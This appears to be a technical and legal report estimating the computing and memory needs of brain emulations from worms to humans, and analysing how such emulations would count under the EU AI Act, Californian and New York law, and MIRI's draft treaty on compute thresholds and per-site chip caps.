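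The estimates at the detailed end of the range look low compared with the mouse cortex simulation, which used 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 9 million neurons, or about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron. If the simulation ran no faster than life, running it in real time would take at least that much. This is more than twice the 500-compartment estimate per neuron and about 235 times the five-compartment estimate. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

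That multiplication may overstate the total for a human brain, because about 69 billion of its neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are small cells that may need far fewer compartments than a cortical neuron. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With or without the cerebellum, a human brain modelled like the mouse cortex would need at least ten times as much arithmetic as the event-driven five-compartment brain, and more if the Fugaku run was slower than real time.

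### Memory access and spike traffic

Each LineShine node can perform 120.6 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so the 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Although its code was carefully optimised, CerebroSim sustained 1.1% of that peak, and the machine was not doing arithmetic for most of the run.

Much of the reason is that the processor keeps waiting for data from memory and then performs very few operations on them. When a neuron fires, the program reads the target, weight and delay of each of the neuron's synapses and adds the weight to an entry for the receiving neuron, which can be anywhere in memory. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in AI training, suits these chips far better because each number fetched from memory is used in many operations.

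The fast memory on a LineShine node can deliver about 8 trillion bytes per second, or one byte for every 15 FLOP the node could perform. If delivering one spike to one synapse means reading 16 bytes and doing between 2 and 10 operations, memory speed would limit the node to roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, or 1 to 4% of its peak, even if every read were perfectly efficient. The nodes actually averaged 1.3 trillion FLOP/s.

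Spikes also have to travel between nodes. A chip can't start the next stage of the simulation until it has every spike that might affect its neurons, and the messages average only 357 bytes, too small to use the network links efficiently. Feng and colleagues reduced the waiting by using the time a spike takes to travel down an axon, which averages about 76 time steps in their model. The program can send a spike early and keep computing while the message is in transit. Together with some bundling of messages, this made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard communication routines. But when they ran half a brain on 18,432 nodes, each node had too little computing to do to fill the time spent communicating, and efficiency fell to 71%.

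The Digital Brain's timings support the same conclusion. Going from 7 to 30 spikes per second multiplied the number of spikes by more than four, but the run took only 1.8 times as long. Extending the trend back to zero spikes suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds the run took at 7 spikes per second would remain. Some of that time goes on updating neurons, but the arithmetic for each GPU's share of them should take at most a few milliseconds of each 65-millisecond step. The rest is probably memory access, fixed communication costs and waiting for the slowest GPU. The Fudan group's 2023 paper also attributes the slowness to memory and communication, and to the brain's uneven structure, which gives some GPUs much more traffic than others.

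These obstacles shrink in a much smaller network. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on four Graphcore chips, which keep memory right beside each processing core. The network ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this benchmark, and updating the neurons took the smallest part of the time. With eight chips, it slowed to 15.6 times faster than real time at best. A single gaming GPU had already run the same network nearly four times faster than real time, so slowness in larger simulations comes from their scale rather than from spiking neurons as such.

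This approach is hard to extend to a whole brain because on-chip memory is small. The network needed at least four chips, each holding 75 million synapses. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million chips.

Newer hardware does not automatically fix the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, peak FLOP/s therefore grows roughly 240-fold, but memory bandwidth only 10-fold and link bandwidth 5-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would be just about enough to store the synapses of one human emulation with plasticity in the standard 32-bit format.

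### Why the human-scale runs needed so little memory

The Digital Brain's GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. That is too little to record each synapse's target, strength and delay. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, note that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses.

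CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. The synapses are static, as in a frozen emulation, and the program draws their targets, weights and delays at random from statistical distributions. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so the same starting value always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can run the formula again to recreate exactly the same synapses, then discard them after use. In a test on a small part of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of its previous level. The index alone cut it to 65%.

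An emulation of a particular person could not use this trick, because its synapses would come from a scan and no short formula would reproduce 170 trillion measured connections. Plasticity would rule out the trick even for a network that started at random, because the program would have to store every change since. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

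CerebroSim still needed a lot of memory to run the whole-brain model, at least 4,608 nodes with 2.7 petabytes in total. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than twenty times the rate the program sustained on four times as many nodes. Memory determined the smallest machine that could run the model, and that machine had far more arithmetic capacity than the program used.

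### How many chips one emulation needs

The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running in real time needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. It also puts the synaptic data at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing that data uncompressed would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The memo's chip estimate is lower because it assumes the data is compressed, as its appendix explains.

The memo starts from 16 bytes per synapse in 32-bit numbers, doubles this to 32 bytes for plasticity, and then cuts the total by about a third by storing many of the numbers in 16 bits. That leaves around 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 40,000 for its pessimistic case. The central figure of 20,000 chips assumes 2 petabytes, and the optimistic figure of 10,000 assumes 1 petabyte. Both rely on the memo's untested idea of deleting weak synapses, which would have to remove about 40%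 of the total in the central case and 70% in the optimistic one. This is an odd way to save memory, since an emulation is meant to copy a particular person's brain.

Even the saving from 16-bit numbers is uncertain, because the plasticity variables might have to stay in 32 bits, as the memo acknowledges. A synapse would then take about 26 bytes instead of 21. The table shows how many H100s are needed just to store 170 trillion synapses, with none deleted.

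| What the emulation stores | Bytes per synapse | Memory | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, mostly 16-bit | 10 | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| Frozen, 32-bit | 16 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| With plasticity, the memo's compression | 21 | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| With plasticity, plasticity variables in 32-bit | 26 | 4.4 petabytes | 55,000 |
| With plasticity, all 32-bit | 32 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |

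These figures assume that software can fill every chip's memory with synapses, which isn't quite possible, but working simulators suggest that the byte counts are realistic. Golosio and colleagues tested a GPU version of NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking networks, that stores each synapse separately in memory. They ran it on up to 1,024 GPUs, with 2.53 billion synapses on each 64 GB chip. Storing 170 trillion synapses at that density would take 67,000 of those chips, or about 54,000 H100s if the number scales with memory. They also built networks with 50% more synapses per chip, which would reduce the total to about 36,000 H100s. If no synapses are deleted, 35,000 to 70,000 H100s is therefore a better range for an emulation that can learn, and a frozen one might need 20,000 to 35,000.

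Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, may be a tighter limit than memory capacity. The memo argues that event-driven updating removes the bandwidth bottleneck, but its calculation assumes that neurons fire only once a second. It allows 64 bytes of memory traffic each time a spike reaches a synapse, or 11 petabytes per second for the whole brain. An H100's memory can move about 3 terabytes per second, but the memo estimates that scattered reads and writes will achieve only 10 to 30% of this. On those figures, the emulation needs 12,000 to 36,000 H100s for bandwidth, fewer than it needs for capacity. If neurons average five spikes per second, it needs 60,000 to 180,000 for bandwidth, more than it needs for capacity.

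The upper part of that range is probably too pessimistic. CerebroSim stores each sending neuron's synapses next to one another, so one memory read can collect several of them, which would make 64 bytes per delivery an overestimate. Still, the brain's average firing rate affects the number of chips more than the memo suggests, and it is one of the less certain numbers in the calculation.

Running the emulation at a tenth of real time cuts its arithmetic and memory traffic to a tenth, but there are just as many synapses to store. Each LineShine node has 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper. A slow emulation that kept most of its synapses in ordinary memory could run on many fewer processors. A count of H100-equivalents is a poor measure of such a machine because it rates chips by their arithmetic and ignores how much memory they have.

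### How little the runs reveal about fidelity

The Digital Brain comes closest to modelling a particular person, since its data came from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. But the scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, and a cube of cortex contains about 830,000 neurons. The team used the scans to estimate how many neurons each cube holds and how strongly it connects to other cubes. Within those estimates, the model connects individual neurons at random. Neurons of the same type in the same cube also draw their synaptic strengths from a shared distribution, so the model contains none of the information that this person's individual synapses might have stored.

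The team then adjusted those distributions until the model's activity matched the person's fMRI signal, which tracks blood flow and gives one value per cube every 0.8 seconds. At rest the match was very close, with an average correlation of 0.93. Much of that match shows that the fitting procedure works, since the team tuned the model to the same recording. They did the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then built the full-size one by drawing from the fitted distributions.

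In a second experiment, the person rated images on a scale from 0 to 10. The team used the fMRI recording to estimate what input the visual cortex had received, fed this into the model, and predicted the ratings from the model's simulated brain activity. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.575, well above chance. However, the model started from a recording of the person's own response to each image, and a regression trained on the real brain's activity converted the model's activity into ratings. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this is a simulation of a narrow set of outputs.

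The comparison for CerebroSim is more limited. Feng and colleagues ran the model under normal and epileptic conditions and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, which fired more irregularly in the epileptic version. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. The Fugaku model is more detailed, but it simulates only the cortex, at rest. Nobody has yet mapped the complete wiring of a mouse brain, so its builders had no such map to copy.

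The runs are also short. When Lu and colleagues compared one-millisecond steps with steps a thousand times shorter, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% after one simulated second, and the error tended to grow over longer periods. They considered this acceptable for fitting an fMRI signal sampled every 0.8 seconds. For an emulation that has to keep behaving like the original person for a day, or 86,400 seconds, the relevant test is whether the errors stay below the brain's own noise. A match to fMRI can't show this, because an average over 830,000 neurons could look right with point neurons, detailed neurons, or the wrong connections.

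## Counting a running emulation against a cumulative compute threshold

Human-scale simulations so far have been short, but an emulation of a person would be meant to run for years. How soon it would pass a cumulative compute threshold depends on how detailed the emulation is, and whether passing it has any legal effect depends on how each law or treaty draft defines training.

### Thresholds in force and in draft

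The lowest threshold now in force is the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute (European Commission, *Article 51*, AI Act text as of July 2026). It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Regulators presume that a model above the threshold matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

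In the United States, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold as President Biden's revoked order, 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law applies to models that are designed for generality of output, adaptable to many distinctive tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act originally had a 10^26 threshold too, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Both states require safety disclosures and incident reports, and neither bans large models. Their additional obligations apply only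 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so a university laboratory running an emulation would be exempt from them.

Bans exist only in proposals. The strictest detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is slightly below what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. MIRI chose it as a precaution, since nobody knows how much compute it takes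 to train a dangerous system.

A treaty can limit the rate of computation as well as the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposed agreements, notes that compute thresholds can be set in FLOP or in FLOP/s. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes both a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running a model.

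| Threshold | Status | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | In force | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, originally 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California |
| US Executive Order 14110, 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Notification of the government |
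| MIRI draft, 10^22 | Proposal | Advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, 10^24 | Proposal | Ban |
| Aguirre, 10^27 in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Proposal | Ban |

### How soon an emulation would reach them

Dividing the threshold by the emulation's FLOP/s gives the time the emulation can run before passing the threshold. The table assumes that every operation counts toward it and that the emulation runs in real time.

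| Level of detail | FLOP/s | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups | 10^15 | 116 days | 32 years | 317 years | 3,200 years | 32,000 years |
| Point neurons, event-driven | 10^16 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years | 3,200 years |
| Five compartments, event-driven, with plasticity | 10^18 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
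| Five compartments, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10^19 | 12 minutes | 20 hours | 8 days | 83 days | 2.3 years |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 1 second | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

MIRI wanted its lower threshold to be high enough that ordinary computing would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s training an AI model would take about a week to reach it, while a five-compartment emulation would reach it within hours.

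Running the emulation more slowly postpones the date it reaches a threshold but doesn't give the emulated person more experience before then. At 10^18 FLOP per simulated second, 10^24 FLOP is enough for 11.6 days of experience, whether they take a week or a year to compute. An 80-year life at this level of detail takes about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any of the thresholds. With event-driven point neurons, it takes about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

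### Plasticity under the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, a running emulation's operations count toward the threshold if they belong to a training run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

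Under the draft, an emulation can have a training run only if it is an AI, defined as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. A working emulation of a person would do all of these, while a simulation of resting mouse cortex performs no task and is probably not AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, and would like to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers towards other routes to superintelligence. Emulation is one such route, so it would be hard to argue that the definition covers it by mistake.

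Parameters are easier to identify in a brain emulation. The draft describes them as specifications of how information propagates through a neural network, such as weights. Synaptic strengths fit that description closely.

A frozen emulation makes no lasting changes to its synaptic strengths, so it has no training run and could operate for a century at any level of detail without using any of its 10^24 FLOP training allowance. Its synapses still weaken for a while after a burst of spikes, but these changes resemble the temporary values that a language model computes while it processes a prompt, which nobody treats as training.

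The strongest argument against counting an emulation with plasticity toward the threshold rests on the word "optimizes". AI developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce a measured error or increase a reward. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes the strength of connections based only on the order of the spikes, and no part of the program measures whether a change helped. A lawyer could reasonably argue that these changes are not optimisation.

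The defence is probably not good enough. The phrase "other search/learning methods" is broad, and brains learn through plasticity. Some plasticity also resembles reinforcement learning, because it depends on dopamine, which many neuroscientists think signals whether an outcome was better than expected. The draft's definition of AI explicitly includes systems that learn from experience and improve. It would be strange if an emulated person could spend ten years becoming a better AI researcher without any of that learning counting as training.

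Another defence uses Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of emulation. If synaptic strengths belong to the brain's state x, then learning changes x while the rule f stays fixed, and the emulation's real parameters are the constants in its plasticity rule. This description is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help much here because the draft names weights as parameters. It could help under a law that doesn't define "parameter".

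If plasticity does count, the rules for monitored runs fit a person badly. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must submit all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing at the facility. A learning emulation's training data are whatever it will see and hear, which nobody can submit in advance. The treaty's technical body can also demand checkpoints, and a checkpoint of an emulation is a copy of the person. Above 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal unless the technical body has granted a carve-out. The draft mentions carve-outs for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, among others, but not for emulation. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

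The limit could be even lower. The draft bans "post-training", meaning training after a model's initial pre-training, above 10^23 FLOP. Fitting an emulation to recordings of brain activity is optimisation, so a regulator could call the fitting pre-training and everything the emulation learns afterwards post-training. An emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s would then reach the limit in about 28 hours. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they explain in their notes that the lower figure is meant to stop people from heavily modifying AI models that already existed when the treaty took effect.

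Freezing an emulation's synapses would also protect it less if the treaty came late. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, argues that once catastrophically dangerous AI systems exist, governments will have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. They could look for prohibited workloads, such as AI research, or allow chips to run only approved models. A frozen emulation of an AI researcher could be flagged under the first method and would need approval under the second.

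### Plasticity under European and American law

Under European law, a provider's obligations also depend on whether it places the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this means supplying the model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. A laboratory that runs an emulation for science would therefore have no duties under this part of the Act, however many FLOP it used, but a company that sold the emulation's work might.

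Such a company would probably have a general-purpose model. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as one case it includes, so it doesn't exclude a model made by scanning a brain. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that doesn't meet this test can still qualify if it is exceptionally versatile, as a human brain is. Smaller projects, such as a simulated mouse cortex, are less likely to be covered. The guidelines list a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only on weather patterns or physical systems as outside the rules, and a simulated mouse cortex is more like that model than like a chatbot.

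For the 10^25 count, the Act's recital 111 includes computation on activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The requirements on intent and timing both help keep an emulation's learning out of the count. Ordinary life isn't intended to enhance anyone's capabilities, although a company that sent its emulation to law school would find that harder to claim. What the emulation learns on the job comes after deployment.

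The guidelines are stricter. They tell providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. They treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after the model reaches the market, and tell providers to monitor the total throughout. A provider who follows them would have to count an emulation's learning at work. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

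It is also unclear how much of the arithmetic contributes "directly" to parameter updates. In the event-driven five-compartment brain, spike-timing plasticity takes about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s out of a total of 3.3 × 10^17. The emulation would reach 10^25 FLOP after nearly 19 years if only the plasticity is counted, or about 11 months if everything is. The broader count seems more consistent with how the Commission treats ordinary AI training. Developers run a neural network forwards to get an output and then backwards to work out how to change the weights, and the Commission counts both passes. An emulation's neurons have to fire before its synapses can change, so simulating the neurons is roughly equivalent to the forward pass.

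In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to updates unless there is a specific reason to exclude it. They also warn that the line between training and running a model is blurring, because some training methods now consist largely of running the model and learning from the results. With a plastic emulation there is no such line, because it learns the whole time it runs.

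Passing the European threshold would not stop anyone from running an emulation. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and an emulation of an ordinary person might well not match them. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. An emulation uses FLOP at a predictable rate, so if its provider intends to run it indefinitely and its operations count toward the threshold, the notification is due almost as soon as the emulation starts.

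California's definition fits emulations less well. The law covers models that are "trained on a broad data set" and designed for generality of output. A scanned brain got its abilities from a life, not from a data set that a developer assembled, and nobody designed it for generality. The compute counted toward the 10^26 threshold includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications applied to the model. Deliberately teaching an emulation new skills might count as a modification, but a developer does not apply the memories it forms of a conversation. The law probably does not cover emulations, frozen or plastic, unless a court reads "trained" very loosely. New York's amended law is similar enough that the answer there is likely the same.

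Running an emulation can also add to another model's compute total. Suppose a company records what an emulation does and trains a less compute-intensive neural network to imitate it. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate training data counts towards the new model unless the data are public, even if the emulation is frozen. At 10^18 FLOP/s, 116 days of recording would add 10^25 FLOP before the company began training the imitation. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, a training run is the process that optimises the parameters, which seems to exclude generating the data beforehand.

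### Copies, pauses and the start of the count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. For an emulation, it is unclear even where to start counting, because the Commission starts a model's lifecycle at its "large pre-training run" and an emulation may never have had one.

The MIRI draft sets its limits per training run and gives no rule for adding runs together. A clock-driven five-compartment emulation uses 10^24 FLOP in 20 hours. As the draft is written, its operators could stop it after 19 hours each day and count each session as a separate run. The emulated person would experience the pause as a night's sleep. Inspectors seem unlikely to accept this, because AI developers also stop and resume their training, and the draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade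 its thresholds.

Copies raise the opposite problem, because adding up their compute can overstate how much any one of them has learned. Under the European guidelines, a model built from existing weights inherits the compute used to train those weights. This is reasonable for a copied emulation, which also inherits what the original learned. But the guidelines also treat everything the same provider does with a model as development of that one model. Ten learning copies running at 10^18 FLOP/s each would then reach 10^25 FLOP together in 11.6 days, instead of the 116 days one copy would take. For ordinary AI, adding up compute across machines often makes sense because developers combine what the machines learn into one set of weights. If ten emulations never share their memories, each learns from only a tenth of their combined compute.

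Aguirre counts every computation whose result could have changed the network, along with all the earlier computations that fed into it. If an emulation is copied, both copies' totals include the compute from before the split, and each copy then adds its own. Pausing an emulation does not change its total. Running a frozen network adds nothing to its training total because the network does not change. All the compute used to run a plastic network counts, so at 10^18 FLOP/s it reaches his cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 32 years.

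Aguirre's second cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, is the only one of these limits that applies to a frozen emulation. The clock-driven five-compartment brain uses a seventh of it and the event-driven version far less, while an emulation at the electrophysiology level needs 100 times the cap. However, Aguirre suggests approximating the rate by the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model, and an emulation needs most of its chips for their memory. One that learns could plausibly need 50,000 H100s, which are rated at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s together. It would count as using half the cap while leaving nearly all of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

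### Converting 32-bit and 64-bit operations

The rules differ in how they count a brain simulator's 32-bit and 64-bit operations. The European Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. California also counts integer operations, which would include much of the bookkeeping in an event-driven simulation, such as looking up which synapse a spike goes to.

The MIRI draft counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. This closes a loophole for developers who train with very short numbers, but it also raises the count for brain simulations that use longer ones. The draft doesn't explain how to calculate the equivalent. Its chip ratings multiply speed by bit length, which would make a 32-bit operation count as two 16-bit operations and a 64-bit operation as four. The clock-driven five-compartment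 emulation, which uses 32-bit arithmetic, would then reach 10^24 operations in 10 hours instead of 20. Another method would be to count the 16-bit operations the same chip could have done in that time. An H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so the emulation would reach 10^24 in about 80 minutes.

The largest discrepancy could come from how a regulator estimates the total. The Commission lets providers count operations from the model's structure, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and average utilisation. Its examples assume 50% utilisation, which is realistic for AI training. For an emulation on 50,000 H100s, that assumption gives 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the emulation would appear to pass 10^25 FLOP in less than five days. The event-driven emulation would actually perform about 3.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and take 11 months. Monitoring software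 can easily produce this mistake, because it often reports the share of time a chip is busy, and a chip waiting for data from memory can look busy. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider would have to count the emulation's operations directly.

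## Fitting an emulation within a limit on chips per site

A cluster cap limits how many chips an emulation can use in one place, regardless of how long it runs or whether its synapses change. MIRI's draft treaty sets the cap so low that almost any human emulation would exceed it.

### The 16-chip cap

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Larger clusters are allowed only in facilities that their government has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the cap.

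The cap covers scientific computers too. The draft's list of examples ends with "every supercomputer", and inspectors must monitor any chips that an operator could set up to train or run AI if their total capacity is above the cap. According to the notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For example, LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that ran CerebroSim, has no GPUs, but *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes processors with built-in matrix units that handle AI training as well as physics simulations.

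Other proposals are looser. The reporting rule in President Biden's revoked order started at about 100,000 H100s, so it would not have covered an emulation on 35,000 to 70,000 chips. Some treaty proposals would have states report their large concentrations of chips without setting a maximum size. Another would build a licence into each chip, allowing an emulation of any size to run, but only while a regulator kept renewing the licences.

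### Is 16 too low?

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that hobbyists would not reach it by accident but low enough to make illegal training impractical. They estimate that sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training.

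Under a cap of 64 H100s instead of sixteen, a small group could reach the level of training the draft bans, about 10^24 FLOP, in about six months. One objection to the lower cap is that it is far stricter than it needs to be, because the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Matching them would take sixteen H100s about 1,000 years even in fast 8-bit arithmetic, and would still take 64 of them centuries. But the draft bans training at a level 500 times lower than those runs.

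The cap could also go down. Scher and colleagues say that it might have to fall to 8, and that without limits on research, better algorithms would shrink the safe cluster size about threefold each year. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately for thirty days, and for longer if the United States and China agreed. A laboratory that had built a simulation to fit just under the cap could suddenly be over it.

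Whether the cap is 8, 16 or 64 chips per site makes little difference for a human emulation but a considerable one for a mouse, as the figures below show.

### A human brain against the cap

The table compares the arithmetic of one human emulation in real time with the cap.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups | 10^15 | 0.06 |
| Point neurons, event-driven, frozen | 5 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
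| Five compartments, event-driven, with plasticity | 5 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 | 30 to 130 |
| Five compartments, clock-driven, frozen | 1.4 × 10^19 | 880 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 630,000 |

If computing speed were the only constraint, fifteen emulations at 10^15 FLOP/s each would fit under the cap, and one made of event-driven point neurons might fit too. Memory is a much bigger obstacle. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, while an emulation that learns needs roughly 3 to 5 petabytes, or 2,300 to 3,900 times as much. Even a point-neuron emulation that doesn't learn would need about 1,300 times what the chips hold.

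Memory could rule out the 10^15 emulations as well. The lowest storage figure for a human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues quote from the 2008 roadmap is 5 × 10^15 bits, or about 625 terabytes, nearly 500 times what sixteen H100s hold. A model of groups of neurons could use less memory by storing only the connections between groups. But it would lose the individual synapses, which probably store most of a person's memories, so it would be hard to call it an emulation of that person.

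The machines that have run large simulations were all far above the cap. The draft rates chips by multiplying speed by bit length, so a LineShine node's 64-bit speed counts as 0.49 H100-equivalents. The 18,432 nodes in the largest CerebroSim run count as about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 560 times the cap. This is a minimum, because the draft doesn't specify which number format to use, and Dongarra's figure for 8-bit arithmetic gives nearly 18,000. The smallest machine that could hold CerebroSim's whole-brain model, at 4,608 nodes, would still count as at least 2,200, or 140 times the cap.

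The program sustained only about 1.5 times the rated speed of sixteen H100s, but the hardware it ran on had hundreds of times the capacity the cap allows. The mouse cortex run on Fugaku shows a similar gap between speed and capacity. Dongarra lists a Fugaku node at 3.4 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so the run's 145,728 nodes count as about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 125 times the cap. The run's estimated speed was less than half the cap.

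All of these machines are much smaller than the largest AI clusters. TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine the fastest supercomputer in the world on the standard benchmark in June 2026, but its full peak of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s is equivalent to only about 11,000 H100s.

### Which animals would fit

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modern GPUs can emulate a worm or a fly, while a mouse needs a fairly small cluster. The table applies the five-compartment, clock-driven estimate to each animal. The memory column assumes plasticity and 32 bytes per synapse. The mouse's synapse count is inferred from Zanichelli and colleagues' compute estimates.

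| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Multiple of the cap | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | about 7,000 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 0.0000001 | 0.2 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 50 million | 4.5 × 10^12 | 0.0003 | 1.6 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 130 billion | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.7 | 4.2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 170 trillion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 880 | 5.4 petabytes |

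A cap of 16 chips per site would not constrain emulations of worms or flies. A fly emulation at this level of detail would use less than a tenth of one H100's 32-bit speed, and a laboratory could add hundreds of compartments per neuron before reaching the cap. Most current work towards a validated emulation is on small animals, so much of it could continue under the cap.

A mouse brain emulation is a borderline case. A clock-driven emulation nominally fits within the cap, but the cap is based on the H100's 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s deliver only about 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so the emulation would run at least ten times slower than real time. An event-driven emulation needs only about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so memory would be the constraint. Without plasticity, and at 10 bytes per synapse, a mouse brain takes about 1.3 terabytes, which would fill all sixteen chips. With plasticity,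 it takes between 2.7 and 4.2 terabytes, or 34 to 52 chips.

A cap of 64 chips would therefore let a university emulate a learning mouse without inspection, while a cap of 8 would rule out even a mouse with fixed synapses on H100s. With 16, a laboratory could comfortably run part of a mouse brain. The 26 billion synapses of the Fugaku cortex model would fit in about 0.8 terabytes with plasticity, but its neurons are far more detailed and would need at least seven times the 32-bit speed of sixteen H100s to run in real time.

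### Buying memory instead of arithmetic

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for AI training, but they chose to count operations per second because those matter more. For a brain simulation, memory matters more, so its builders could stay under the cap by buying hardware with a lot of memory that performs few operations per second.

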